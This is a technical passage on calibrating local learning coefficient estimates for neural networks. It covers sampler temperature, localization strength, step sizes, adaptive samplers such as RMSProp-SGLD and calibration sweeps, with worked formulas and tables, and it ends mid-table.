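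The guarantee also needs large mini-batches, which the paper calls a weakness because SGLD normally uses small ones. Its probability of failure grows with roughly the square of the chain length, so a chain of 4,000 steps needs far stricter assumptions than one of 100. The paper argues that A and B are plausibly small but does not measure them. If Q were 10, which fits the gradient sizes that other researchers report for large language models, and M were 20, the bound at the Pythia settings would be 10A + 20B. Keeping the difference between the estimates below 1 would then require A to be about 0.05 and B about 0.025.

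The bound rises quickly with nβ. For the same Q and M and with γ = 300, its first term is 1.25A at nβ = 5, 10A at nβ = 10 and 98A at nβ = 14, and the condition fails at nβ = 15. Keeping the bound small at a higher nβ requires smaller A and B, which means removing only weaker modes. The paper's discussion section concludes that β controls the resolution of the estimate, so rarer word pairs start to affect the estimate as β rises. It adds that published work on transformers has tuned β but not yet studied its effect well.

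This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which gives an upper limit on the effect of weak modes and no lower limit. A rising limit does not prove that the estimate responds to anything. A simple calculation supports the idea better. Suppose that a network has a mechanism for a pattern that occurs in one example in 10,000, and that breaking the mechanism raises the loss on those examples by 5 and changes nothing else. The average loss then rises by 0.0005. At nβ = 30, the posterior gives the broken network 98.5% of the probability density of the intact one, so the sampler breaks the mechanism almost freely. The damage can add at most 0.015 to the estimate. At nβ = 72,000, the broken network is about 10¹⁶ times less probable, and the need to keep the mechanism intact restricts where the chain can go. A low nβ thus leaves rare patterns out of the estimate even if the network has learned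 them perfectly. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

### Experiments that vary the temperature

*Interpreting Complexity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares estimates at several temperatures. It records the loss of each input separately while the sampler runs, which splits the LLC estimate into one value per input. In one experiment, the network classifies handwritten digits and has to memorise the 10% of training examples with wrong labels. The estimate for the mislabelled digits at high temperature rose steadily over training, while the estimate for the other digits stayed about the same.

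The second experiment uses a two-layer transformer that performs both addition and multiplication in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. At high temperature, the values for the multiplication problems formed no clear pattern. As the temperature fell, low values began to form spirals across the multiplication table, which itself has a repeating structure because products wrap around at 29. The post also groups inputs by how their losses rise and fall together during sampling, and these groups changed with temperature too. At one temperature the addition problems split by answer, and at another they formed a single cluster while the multiplication problems split by the size of their numbers.

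These results support the idea that changing β can reveal different structure, but they don't establish what a particular β measures. Changing the temperature also changes the sampler's error, because the largest safe step depends on nβ, and the post reports no check that separates this effect from a change in the structure being measured. The post's explanation is also inconsistent. It first describes the sampler as exploring widely at high temperature, which agrees with the formula for the posterior. It later claims that high temperature damages only mechanisms that matter to few inputs, and that low temperature reaches the widely used ones. The formula implies the opposite, because a higher temperature allows larger increases in loss, and therefore damage to more important mechanisms.

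*Dynamics of Transient Structure* also ran its sampler at several values of nβ and several step sizes on a selection of checkpoints to find settings at which the sampler worked. It did not compare what can be learned from the estimates at different temperatures.

### Localization near a degenerate minimum

For a quadratic loss, γ matters only through the cutoff curvature. Cai derives a different rule for degenerate losses, using the test function u²v². This loss is zero along both axes, so its minima form a cross. Its LLC is ½, but the volume of its low-loss region also contains a factor of log(1/δ). The simple derivation of the estimator leaves out such factors.

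Cai describes localization by a radius h, with γ = 1/h², and writes t for nβ. If the pull is centred on the crossing point, a perfect sampler returns

λ̂ = ½ + z (1 − K₁(z)/K₀(z)), with z = 1/(8th⁴)

K₀ and K₁ are modified Bessel functions, which most numerical software can evaluate. When th⁴ is large, this is close to

λ̂ ≈ ½ − 1 / (log(16th⁴) − 0.577)

The correction shrinks only as the logarithm of th⁴ grows. An estimate of 0.45 requires th⁴ to be about 54 million, or a γ of about 0.04 at nβ = 72,000. An estimate of 0.49 requires th⁴ to be about 10⁴², so no realistic setting recovers the LLC of this two-parameter function to within 0.01. Any such shortfall comes from the posterior, so better sampling cannot reduce it.

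The quadratic formula depends on nβ/γ, whereas th⁴ equals nβ/γ². Two pairs of settings can therefore give the same estimate for every quadratic direction but different estimates for degenerate ones. For example, nβ = 30 with γ = 1 and nβ = 300 with γ = 10 both have a cutoff curvature of 0.033, but for u²v² the first pair gives an estimate of 0.33 and the second gives 0.24. The estimate also depends on nβ/γ² for any loss that rises purely as the fourth power of distance from w*, so reporting the cutoff curvature alone does not fully describe the scale of an estimate.

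Cai also ran a sampler on this function at nβ = 10,000 with radii from 0.05 to 50. As in Cai's test of u², the sampler used exact gradients for 100,000 steps, and the baseline was the known minimum loss. The pull was centred at the point (0.2, 0.2), a short distance from the cross, which makes the test resemble a checkpoint that has not reached a minimum. The table compares Cai's measurements with the exact formula, which assumes a pull centred on the crossing point:

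| Radius h | γ | Exact value, centred on the crossing point | Measured mean (standard deviation over five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.04 | 1.73 (0.11) |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.49 (0.09) |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.31 | 0.33 (0.10) |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.38 (0.08) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.39 (0.06) |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.40 (0.07) |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.39 (0.07) |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 0.46 | 0.39 (0.07) |

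The estimate is high at the smallest radius because the centre is above the minimum. The loss at (0.2, 0.2) is 0.0016, or 16 when multiplied by nβ. A tight pull holds the chain part of the way up the slope between the minimum and the centre, so the estimate mostly reflects the centre's height above the minimum. A practitioner, who doesn't know the minimum, would subtract the loss at the centre instead and get about −14 from the same run. This effect fades as the radius grows and the chain can reach the cross. Confinement still lowers the estimate at a radius of 0.2, which helps to explain the dip to 0.33.

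As h increases from 1 to 50, the exact value rises from 0.41 to 0.46, but the measured value barely changes. Cai therefore warns against concluding from the measured values that localization no longer matters, and calls their stability an observation about one sampler on one toy problem.

Weakening the pull probably had no visible effect over the flat stretch because the length of the chain already limited how far it could move. In the convention used for ε so far, Cai's step size is 0.00001, so 100,000 steps carry a chain a distance of only about 1 along a flat axis. At that distance, a pull with a radius of 10 or 50 has almost no effect. The measured results for radii of 20 and 50 are identical to four decimal places, as one would expect if the runs used the same random numbers and the pull made no difference. The rough rule of adding 1/(εT) to γ, where T is the number of steps, leads to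 the same conclusion. Here 1/(εT) is 1, and with that addition the exact formula rises only from 0.40 at h = 1 to 0.41 at h = 50.

The same thing can happen in a neural network, where there is no exact formula to reveal it. If an estimate stays constant as γ falls, a simple test is to run a longer chain at the weakest γ. If the estimate then changes, it was stable only because every chain in the comparison ended at about the same distance from its starting point.

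### The choices in practice

For small models, it can be feasible to use the theoretical value β = 1/log n, as Lau and colleagues did for their deep linear networks. This value stays closest to the definition of the LLC and suits work that compares estimates with known values. It suits transformer checkpoints much less well because of the leftover gradient and the gradient noise.

One compromise is to set nβ as close to its theoretical value as the sampler allows. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* looked for combinations of nβ and step size at which the estimate did not depend on the step size, then took the largest nβ among them. This gives a reason for the chosen value and limits sampler error. But the largest workable nβ depends on the architecture, the batch size and the computing budget, so two groups that follow the same procedure can measure at different resolutions. The paper describes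 this tuning only for nβ and the step size. It does not explain how γ = 0.01 was chosen, even though it names localization strength as the setting that most needs calibration at checkpoints that are not minima.

Hoogland and colleagues give a simpler rule, nβ = m/log m, which uses the batch size m in place of the dataset size. Watanabe's theorem does not justify this substitution, because the chain draws a new batch at every step and so responds to the loss on the whole dataset. Under this rule, batch size also helps define the quantity being measured, because enlarging the batch to reduce noise raises nβ.

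Researchers who work with very large models may prefer a strong pull and short chains, as in the Pythia settings of nβ = 10, γ = 300 and 100 steps. These runs take little compute, and the chain stays close to the checkpoint. The estimate then covers mainly the steepest directions, and it still depends on chain length. *Modes of Sequence Models* lists step sizes of 0.0001 and 0.00001 for these experiments. After 100 steps, a flat direction has reached about 95% of its final variance at the larger step size but only 26% at the smaller one. By the rough rule, the cutoff curvature is about 40 at the larger step size and 130 at the smaller one, although nβ and γ are the same.

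The most informative option is a profile, a set of estimates at several values of nβ, γ, or both. Cai argues for a profile over the radius because features that appear at every scale are more convincing than those that depend on one. Cai applies this to a digit classifier at four radii, and distinguishes it from lengthening the chain or changing the burn-in, which tests whether the sampler has settled at a given scale. A profile over nβ would also show how the estimate changes with resolution. Combining four values of nβ with four of γ takes 16 times as many runs as using one value of each, but profiling a few checkpoints may be enough to learn how strongly the results depend on the choice.

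A comparison based on the two scaling rules takes less compute. Multiplying both nβ and γ by 10 and dividing the step size by 10 leaves the contribution of every quadratic direction unchanged, along with its errors from finite steps and short chains. Mini-batch noise grows, so the batch has to be 10 times larger to compensate. If the estimate still changes by more than its random scatter, the loss around the checkpoint is not purely quadratic at that scale, and no single cutoff curvature determines which directions contribute to the estimate. This comparison follows from the formulas but has not yet been shown to work on a real network.

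None of these options identifies a correct pair of values for β and γ. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, whose method samples from the same localized posterior, acknowledges that there is still no principled rule for choosing them.

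## Choosing the step size and the sampler

With nβ and γ fixed, the step size and the sampler affect only how close a run comes to the correct posterior average. The stability limit for a quadratic loss, εa = 4, does not carry over to deep networks, where the curvature changes as the chain moves. Researchers therefore test samplers on losses whose correct answer they know.

### Why no step size is guaranteed to be safe

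Theorems about Langevin samplers usually assume that the curvature of the loss is bounded across parameter space. Hitchcock and Hoogland review these theorems and prove that deep linear networks break the assumption. Each output of a network with M layers is a sum of products of M weights, one from each layer, so the squared error is a polynomial of degree 2M in the weights. Its gradient grows like the distance from the origin to the power 2M − 1. This growth is linear only for a single layer, which is also the only case without degenerate minima.

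They also cite a 2011 proof by Martin Hutzenthaler, Arnulf Jentzen and Peter Kloeden that updates of this kind diverge whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. The proof concerns averages over many runs. Blow-ups become rarer as the step size shrinks, but they are so large that they still dominate the average.

A network one unit wide shows how a blow-up happens. If it has two layers, a target of zero and the same weight w in both layers, its loss is w⁴. At nβ = 30 and ε = 0.0001, and without noise or localization, one update is

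w ← w (1 − 0.006 w²)

Beyond |w| ≈ 18, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step carries the chain past the minimum to a point further out on the other side. A chain at twice this threshold moves to 14 times the threshold in one step, and the next three steps take it to about 5,500, 3 × 10¹¹ and 7 × 10³⁴ times the threshold. The fifth step overflows single-precision arithmetic, and the program soon returns NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity). Localization can't prevent this because its pull grows only linearly with distance.

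Depth narrows the safety margin. The posterior typically keeps w near 0.3 in this example, about 60 times closer to the minimum than the threshold. With ten layers the loss is w²⁰, the posterior keeps w near 0.7, and the threshold is about 1.3. A smaller step moves the threshold outwards in both cases but never removes it. (These figures come from the update rule, not from an experiment.)

Most real runs nevertheless finish and return sensible estimates. Hitchcock and Hoogland call why this happens an open theoretical problem. They suggest that the answer depends on which region a chain effectively explores, since their experiments have no boundary and a proof for a bounded parameter space would not cover them.

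### A step-size sweep on u²v²

Cai tested eight step sizes on the loss u²v², whose minima form a cross, with inverse temperature nβ = 10,000 and localization radius 2. The other settings matched Cai's test of different radii, including the pull toward (0.2, 0.2). With these settings, a perfect sampler would return an estimate of 0.43.

The table lists Cai's scaled step size, εnβ/2. The third column is a prediction that treats run length as extra localization by adding 1/(εT) to γ in the exact formula. The last column is an alternative estimate that Cai computes from the same sampler by multiplying the variance of the sampled loss by (nβ)². It needs no baseline, and as nβ grows it approaches the same LLC.

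| Scaled step size | LLC estimate (standard deviation over five runs) | Predicted from run length | Variance-based estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.31 (0.80) | – | 4.06 (2.92) |
| 0.001 | 0.30 (0.25) | 0.25 | 0.23 (0.19) |
| 0.005 | 0.33 (0.17) | 0.35 | 0.37 (0.32) |
| 0.01 | 0.35 (0.08) | 0.38 | 0.40 (0.20) |
| 0.05 | 0.40 (0.04) | 0.41 | 0.43 (0.10) |
| 0.1 | 0.45 (0.07) | 0.42 | 0.48 (0.11) |
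| 0.5 | 0.52 (0.12) | 0.43 | 3.07 (4.90) |
| 1 | 0.57 (0.14) | 0.43 | 9.45 (17.14) |

The estimate of 3.31 at the smallest step is due to where the chain starts. It starts above the minimum, where nβ times the loss is 16, and is still descending when the run ends. Without noise, this descent would give an average of about 4.2 over the retained draws. In the quadratic example, a step that was too small made the estimate too low because the chain started at the minimum, so the direction of the error depends on the starting point. It also depends on the baseline, since the same run would have given about −13 if the baseline had been the loss at the starting point.

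As the step size increases from 0.001 to 0.05, the estimates rise in much the same way as the run-length prediction. Larger steps let the chain explore more of the cross in the same number of steps.

At 0.5 and above, the step is too large for part of the region that the chain visits. The curvature across an arm of the cross grows with the square of the distance along it. At a scaled step size of 0.05, the chain becomes unstable only beyond about 4.5 from the centre, which is further than it usually gets. At 0.5, it becomes unstable beyond 1.4, a distance it easily reaches. The variance-based estimate rises to 3.07 because rare excursions to high loss affect a variance much more than a mean. The ordinary estimate rises only to 0.52 and then 0.57. Cai describes the result at the largest step size as numerical divergence, but someone who saw only the 0.57 would have little reason to suspect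 it.

Cai chose a step size of 0.05 because its estimates varied least between runs, but five runs are too few to support that ranking. In Cai's test of different radii, the same nominal settings gave a standard deviation of 0.070 instead of 0.042, slightly more than the 0.068 at a step size of 0.1. Variation between runs also measures only how well the runs agree, so it would not reveal an error they share.

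### How RMSProp-SGLD sets its steps

Plain SGLD uses one step size for every parameter, so the steepest direction limits how fast the chain can explore the flattest one. RMSProp-SGLD gives each parameter its own step size, based on the size of its recent gradients. Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced the method in 2016, borrowing the scaling rule from RMSProp, a common algorithm for training neural networks.

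Hitchcock and Hoogland give pseudocode for the version they tested. At each step, the program draws a mini-batch and computes the gradient gᵢ of its loss for every parameter i. It then updates a running average of the squared gradient:

vᵢ ← b vᵢ + (1 − b) gᵢ²

The average starts at 1. The decay rate b is slightly below 1, and at b = 0.99 the average covers roughly the last 100 steps. The program divides the base step size by the square root of this average:

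εᵢ = ε / √vᵢ

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The parameter then moves by the usual SGLD rule with its own step size:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − (εᵢ/2) ( nβ gᵢ + γ (wᵢ − wᵢ*) ) + √εᵢ · ξᵢ

The scaling applies to the drift, the pull towards w* and the noise. Scaling only the drift would upset the balance between drift and noise that makes the chain sample the posterior.

If each direction in the three-direction quadratic example corresponds to one parameter, typical gradients are proportional to the square root of the curvature, whether they come mostly from mini-batch noise or from the chain's displacement. At nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the ratio between the fastest and slowest directions falls from about 2,300 to about 23, and the number of steps needed falls with it. Real networks gain less because their steep and flat directions usually mix many parameters.

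Because vᵢ already includes the current gᵢ², the rule also prevents the loss from moving a parameter by more than εnβ/(2√(1 − b)) in one step, however large the gradient. Plain SGLD has no such limit, which is why the w⁴ example could diverge. However, preconditioning can make the steps very large for parameters with tiny gradients.

Step sizes do not transfer between plain SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD. In RMSProp-SGLD, if a parameter's gradients are around 0.01, a base step size ε of 0.0001 gives it an actual step size of about 0.01. Someone who copies ε from a study that used plain SGLD may therefore be taking steps a hundred times too large.

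### The deep linear network benchmark

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks: SGLD, RMSProp-SGLD, AdamSGLD, SGHMC and SGNHT. AdamSGLD uses the same scaling as RMSProp-SGLD and also replaces the current gradient with a running average. SGHMC adds momentum and friction, and SGNHT adjusts the friction automatically.

In the version of July 2025, the networks came in four sizes:

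| Approximate parameters | Layers | Width of each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 |
| 1 million | 2–20 | 100–1,000 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 |

There were 100 learning problems for each size. For every problem, the program drew an architecture at random, generated its weights, and reduced the rank of about half the layers to make the minimum more degenerate. The data were a million inputs with noisy outputs from the same network. Each estimate used the last 10% of a single 50,000-step chain, with batches of 500, γ = 1, and β = 1/log n. The experiments took about 1,000 GPU hours.

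Aoyagi's formula, used for the true values, gives the smallest LLC among all the optimal parameters of a network. Weights drawn at random, as in the July version and in the earlier tests by Lau and colleagues, may be at an optimal point with a higher LLC, so the formula gives only a lower bound there. A later revision of the benchmark avoids this problem by constructing "special" parameters, for which the formula is exact. It also adds networks with "generic" parameters and computes their LLC with a separate algorithm. That algorithm is too slow for large networks, so these have at most about 10,000 parameters.

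The main measure is the relative error, the difference between the estimate and the true LLC divided by the true LLC. All five samplers reached an average relative error near zero at some step size. For plain SGLD, however, a significant share of runs diverged at those step sizes, and the average excludes runs that returned NaN. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD estimated the LLC accurately and ranked networks correctly over wider ranges of step sizes, and their estimates varied less for a given average error. Their advantage was clear at the three larger sizes but less so at 100,000 parameters, so Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on the size of the problem.

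The formulas for a quadratic loss help explain the gap. With nβ at about 72,000 and a batch size of 500, mini-batch noise inflates a direction's variance by more than 10% unless εa is below about 0.005. A direction also needs εa of at least 0.00006 to reach 95% of its final variance within 50,000 steps. Plain SGLD can therefore meet both limits only if the curvatures a differ by a factor of no more than about 90. With RMSProp scaling, the same limits apply to the square root of the curvature, so the range widens to a factor of about 8,000. This calculation uses the benchmark's noise level and assumes that each parameter has its own curvature. If a network's curvatures differ by more than a factor of 90, plain SGLD can reach an average error of zero only when the excess variance in steep directions offsets the shortfall in flat directions that have not yet reached their final variance.

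In the revised version, estimates scattered more at the special parameters than at the generic ones, which are less degenerate. SGLD was accurate at generic parameters but consistently underestimated the LLC at special ones. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD gave less scattered estimates but overestimated the LLC at generic parameters. A sampler that performs well at one kind of minimum may be biased at another, which matters when degeneracy changes over training.

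### Abrupt failure as a warning

Above a certain step size, RMSProp-SGLD fails suddenly. Its loss trace spikes sharply, and its estimates exceed the highest possible LLC, half the parameter count, by orders of magnitude. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces can look normal even when the step is too large. Hitchcock and Hoogland count the sudden failure as an advantage because researchers who study an ordinary network have no true LLC to compare with. They would notice an absurd estimate and know to reduce the step size, but they would miss a moderate error.

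This is a good reason to prefer RMSProp-SGLD to AdamSGLD when the two are otherwise similar, but the warning appears only when the step size is far too large. It doesn't reveal chains that have stopped too early, and the estimate may already be somewhat inflated at step sizes just below the one where the sampler fails.

They also compared the samplers on a small language model, a transformer with four attention layers and no other processing layers, trained for 75,000 steps on a filtered text corpus. At checkpoints throughout training, they estimated the LLC of individual attention heads by letting only one head's weights vary at a time. They ran both samplers at step sizes of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003.

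For the head whose results are shown, RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves across a wider range of the step sizes tested than SGLD did, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD returned NaN, whereas SGLD could return plausible numbers with no obvious sign of a problem.

The check supports the benchmark but is weaker evidence, because nobody knows the true LLC of an attention head. It can show that a sampler's estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. RMSProp-SGLD also divides each step size by the size of the gradient, so the four step sizes may lie in a good range for one sampler and a poor range for the other. A fairer comparison would give each sampler its own range, wide enough to include step sizes that are clearly too small and clearly too large.

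### Whether adaptive steps bias the estimate

A step size that depends on the chain's position can change the distribution being sampled. If steps are larger in one region, the chain leaves that region sooner and spends less time there. An exact method compensates with a correction term that contains the derivative of the step size with respect to the parameters. Computing this term usually requires second derivatives of the loss, which roughly doubles the time and memory for each step.

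Li and colleagues argued that RMSProp-SGLD can do without the correction. The current gradient contributes only a fraction 1 − b to the running average, so the derivative of the average is small. Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2025), in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, showed that this argument fails. With very small steps the chain hardly moves while the average updates, so the average follows the current position closely even though each gradient contributes little to it. For one parameter and the full gradient, the chain then samples a density proportional to

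p(w) / G(w)

where p is the intended density and G is the scaling factor, here 1/√v. At a minimum the gradient vanishes and G becomes very large, so the chain spends almost no time at the point where the posterior is highest.

Rensmeyer and Niggemann confirmed this with a standard normal distribution as the target. They ran the sampler for 10 million steps with a step size of 0.0001 and a decay rate of 0.9, using an implementation that kept a small part of the correction. The draws matched their formula, with a deep dip at the centre, where the target peaks. The formula gives a variance of 1.9, while the target's variance is 1.

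The same formula shows how inaccurate an LLC estimate could be. Without localization, the estimate in this limit is 1 for any one-parameter loss that rises as a power of the distance from its minimum. This is because the density becomes proportional to |L′(w)| exp(−nβL(w)), which makes nβL an exponential random variable with mean 1. The correct values are ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴, so the estimate would contain no information about degeneracy.

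Hitchcock and Hoogland's RMSProp-SGLD has no correction term, so in principle the result applies to it. Their AdamSGLD also scales the noise for each parameter, unlike the algorithm of the same name that Rensmeyer and Niggemann analysed, which adds equal noise to every parameter and samples too narrow a distribution. For very small steps, the averaged gradient in Hitchcock and Hoogland's version matches the current gradient, so it has the same bias as RMSProp-SGLD.

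The benchmark uses mini-batches, so it does not meet the conditions under which the bias is largest. At its settings, mini-batch noise contributes about 70 times as much to the squared gradient as the chain's displacement from w* does. The noise level barely changes near w*, so the scaling barely changes either. By the one-parameter formula, the remaining bias would raise a quadratic direction's contribution by only about 1.4%. This is consistent with the near-zero errors in the benchmark, and it means the bias probably doesn't explain much of the overestimation at generic parameters. Finite steps and mini-batch noise also push estimates upwards.

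Low values of nβ offer less protection against this bias. At nβ = 30 and a batch size of 1,024, displacement would contribute about 34 times as much as noise if gradient noise matches curvature, as it does in a well-specified model. The scaling could then depend strongly on position, at least in directions where the chain moves slowly compared with the averaging window. In fast directions, the chain crosses its whole range within the window, so the average stays almost constant. These calculations treat each parameter separately, and no published experiment has measured the bias for LLC estimates on transformers.

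Smaller steps, the usual remedy for sampling error, do not work here because they bring the chain closer to the biased limit. A decay rate nearer to 1 helps by lengthening the averaging window. Freezing the running averages after burn-in would remove the bias entirely, since a constant scaling needs no correction, but the steps would no longer adapt as the chain moves into new regions. Comparing estimates from the same checkpoint with adaptive and frozen scaling would show how much the bias matters for a given network.

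### The acceptance probability

Lau and colleagues recommend a check on the step size that doesn't require a known LLC. It comes from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a slower sampler that proposes a step and then decides at random whether to accept it. For a step from w to w′, the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and

p(w′) q(w | w′) / ( p(w) q(w′ | w) )

Here p is the localized posterior, and q(w′ | w) is the probability density that an update from w lands at w′. SGLD approximates a continuous process in which moves in both directions between two points are equally common, so the ratio is 1. Finite steps break this balance, but SGLD accepts every step anyway, so a low acceptance probability is a sign that the step size is distorting the distribution.

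This probability depends on the number of parameters as well as on the step size. For a quadratic loss and draws from the correct posterior, the average acceptance probability is approximately

2Φ( −⅛ √Σ(εaᵢ)³ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Each direction adds to the sum, so tiny errors accumulate across a large network:

| εa in every direction | Inflation of the variance | Acceptance, one direction | Acceptance, a million directions |
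|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.9999 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.9997 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 0.999 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.997 | below 0.001 |

The rows could also describe four networks that share one step size but differ in curvature by a factor of up to ten. Their acceptance probabilities range from 0.90 to almost zero, while the inflation stays below 3%. The size classes of the deep linear benchmark mix networks that differ greatly in depth and width, so using one step size for a whole class can produce a similar spread. An average over the class would hide the networks for which the step is too large. A single target acceptance probability for all networks would also be misleading, because a value near zero means a small error in a large network but a serious one in a small network.

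The formula assumes the gradient is exact, so it leaves out the variance that mini-batches add. At the benchmark's settings, that variance is about 70 times the inflation from finite steps, so a run could pass the check with a badly inflated estimate. An exact calculation also needs the loss and gradient on the full dataset at both ends of a step, so repeating it often takes a lot of compute.

Very small steps always pass the acceptance check, because the acceptance probability approaches 1 as ε approaches zero. The check can therefore set an upper limit on the step size, but finding the lower limit requires running longer chains to see whether the estimate is still changing.

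## Running a calibration sweep

A calibration sweep estimates the LLC over a grid of settings at a few checkpoints, so that researchers can choose one combination before they compute a full training curve. The choice still takes judgement, and van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) warn in *DevInterp*, a Python library for LLC estimation, that the procedure is "more of an art than a science" and takes time to get working reliably.

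*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, by Liam Carroll and colleagues, describes a calibration in enough detail to follow from start to finish. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. Each model was trained on a different number of rules, from 1 to 32,768, except for one that had an unlimited supply. A model can memorise a small set of rules, but it learns a general method when there are many. They wanted to use the same sampler settings for every model so that they could compare the estimates.

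### Checkpoints, localization and the grid

The sweep needs checkpoints from early, middle and late training because curvature changes as a network learns, and a step size that works at one point can fail at another. Carroll and colleagues swept several models at several training steps each and judged convergence at 25 checkpoints. Convergence was worst at the final checkpoints of models trained on few rules, which a sweep over one model halfway through training would have missed. Each extra checkpoint requires running the whole grid again, so three to five per model is a reasonable start.

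The next choice is γ, which stays fixed during the first sweep because a grid over three settings takes a lot of compute. For chains that diverge or move into regions of lower loss, Lau and colleagues suggest a γ between 1 and 10, but they warn that a much stronger pull can outweigh the gradient of the loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the language model Pythia-1B and found that under standard localization the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only the pull.

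A rough calculation before any run can expose the first problem, that the chain may leave the small neighbourhood it is meant to sample. Along a flat direction, a chain of T steps moves about √(εT) or 1/√γ, whichever is smaller. In Carroll and colleagues' final runs this is about 0.45. They used PyTorch's default initialisation, which gives weights in a layer with 512 inputs a typical size of about 0.026. A weight that the loss does not constrain can therefore move by more than ten times its initial size.

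The grid pairs every ε with every nβ, both spaced logarithmically, because the sampler's errors depend on products of the settings. A factor of about 3 between neighbouring step sizes is fine enough to show a flat region. The range should be wide enough to include failures at both ends. For a toy model, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) swept step sizes from 0.0000001 to 0.01 and inverse temperatures from 10 to 10,000.

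Shorter chains reduce the compute a sweep needs. Carroll and colleagues used 1,000 draws after 500 burn-in steps for the sweep, compared with 4,000 steps in the final runs. A sweep over three checkpoints, nine step sizes and four values of nβ, with two of these shorter chains per combination, takes 324,000 gradient steps. Running ten checkpoints at their final settings takes about as many, at 32,000 steps each.

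LLC estimation reportedly takes about one TPU-hour per training run, compared with three to four TPU-hours for the training itself. If a sampling step takes as long as a training step, an hour allows 37,500 to 50,000 steps, enough to estimate the LLC at little more than one checkpoint. The figure therefore seems to describe a single estimate per model. At that speed, a curve with 100 checkpoints would take 60 to 90 TPU-hours, so the sweep takes little compute compared with recomputing the curve.

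### Reading the plot

The results are easiest to read when plotted with ε on a logarithmic horizontal axis, one line for each nβ, and one panel for each checkpoint. Carroll and colleagues put models in rows and training steps in columns, and marked diverged chains with open circles along the top edge of each panel.

A typical line has three parts. At the smallest step sizes the chain hardly leaves w*, so the estimate is too low. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes such a chain as frozen, with an estimate near zero. As ε grows, the line rises and then flattens into a plateau. At the largest step sizes the line rises again and the chains diverge.

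Carroll and colleagues chose from the combinations on a plateau by taking the largest nβ and then the largest ε, which lets the chain explore more widely in fewer steps. This gave nβ = 30 and ε = 0.00005, with γ fixed at 0.01.

Taking the largest ε is risky because the plateau ends next to the region where chains fail. By the quadratic formulas, the chosen ε keeps inflation below 10% for curvatures up to about 240, and chains diverge above about 2,700. A checkpoint outside the sweep could be more sharply curved than any in it. Using the next smaller ε on the grid gives a safety factor of about 3 but requires three times as many steps for the same exploration.

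Plateaus for larger values of nβ lie at smaller ε, because the errors depend mostly on the product of ε, nβ and the curvature. Plotting against εnβ instead of ε should therefore make the lines overlap if the loss is quadratic and γ is negligible. If the lines still differ, the likely causes are mini-batch noise, localization, or a loss whose shape changes with scale.

### Loss traces, burn-in and chain length

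The plateau narrows the choice to a few combinations, and the loss traces then show how long to run the chains. Carroll and colleagues chose their burn-in of 2,500 steps by eye, then applied three numerical diagnostics to the remaining 1,500 draws in each of the 8 chains.

The Geweke diagnostic is the difference between the mean of the first tenth of the retained draws and the mean of the last half, divided by the expected random error. Values between −2 and 2 are normally acceptable. Most of Carroll and colleagues' chains were far outside this range. They attributed this to the test's sensitivity to tiny trends, disregarded the Geweke values, and introduced the relative percentage difference, which expresses the same difference as a percentage of the overall mean. It was below 1% at 16 of the 25 checkpoints and below 2% at 22.

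The two results do not conflict. A large Geweke value means the trend is too big to be chance, and a small percentage means it is slow. A slow trend can still matter, because the flattest directions may keep adding to the loss for a very long time. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slight upward slope in the trace can mean the estimate is much too low, so the trace should be truly flat.

A drift that is a small percentage of the loss can still be a large share of the loss's rise above the baseline, which is what the estimate measures. If the sampled loss averages 0.51 and the baseline is 0.50, a drift of 1% of the loss is about 0.005, or half of the rise. Dividing the drift by the rise instead avoids this problem.

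The third diagnostic, the Gelman–Rubin statistic, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and values below 1.1 or 1.2 usually count as good. It works best when the chains start far apart. In LLC estimation they all start at w*, so a low value may only mean that none of them has moved far from it.

Carroll and colleagues call their final settings a compromise and accept that some checkpoints may not have converged. They used the same settings throughout to compare models fairly. However, the unconverged checkpoints were mostly the final checkpoints of models trained on few rules. The study finds that the estimates for these models start below that of the general solution and rise past it as the number of rules grows. If the chains at the unconverged checkpoints were still climbing, their estimates were too low, and incomplete sampling may have exaggerated part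 of this pattern. Running longer chains at those few checkpoints would show whether it did.

The plateau found in the sweep may not hold if the chains are later lengthened. At ε = 0.00005 and nβ = 30, a direction needs a curvature of about 1.3 to reach 95% of its final variance in the 1,500 steps of a sweep chain, but only about 0.5 in 4,000 steps. Directions with curvatures between these values reach that level only in the longer chains, so the sweep did not test them. Repeating three neighbouring step sizes at the final length is enough to check that the plateau is still there.

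### What a flat region shows

A plateau shows that the steep directions have settled and that the step size barely inflates them. It gives little information about flat directions that the chain has not explored. Consider a quadratic loss with 10 directions of curvature 10 and 100 directions of curvature 0.0001. For exact gradients and Carroll and colleagues' final nβ, γ and chain length, the formulas give these averages:

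| Step size ε | From the 10 steep directions | From the 100 flat directions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 3.10 | 0.000 | 3.10 |
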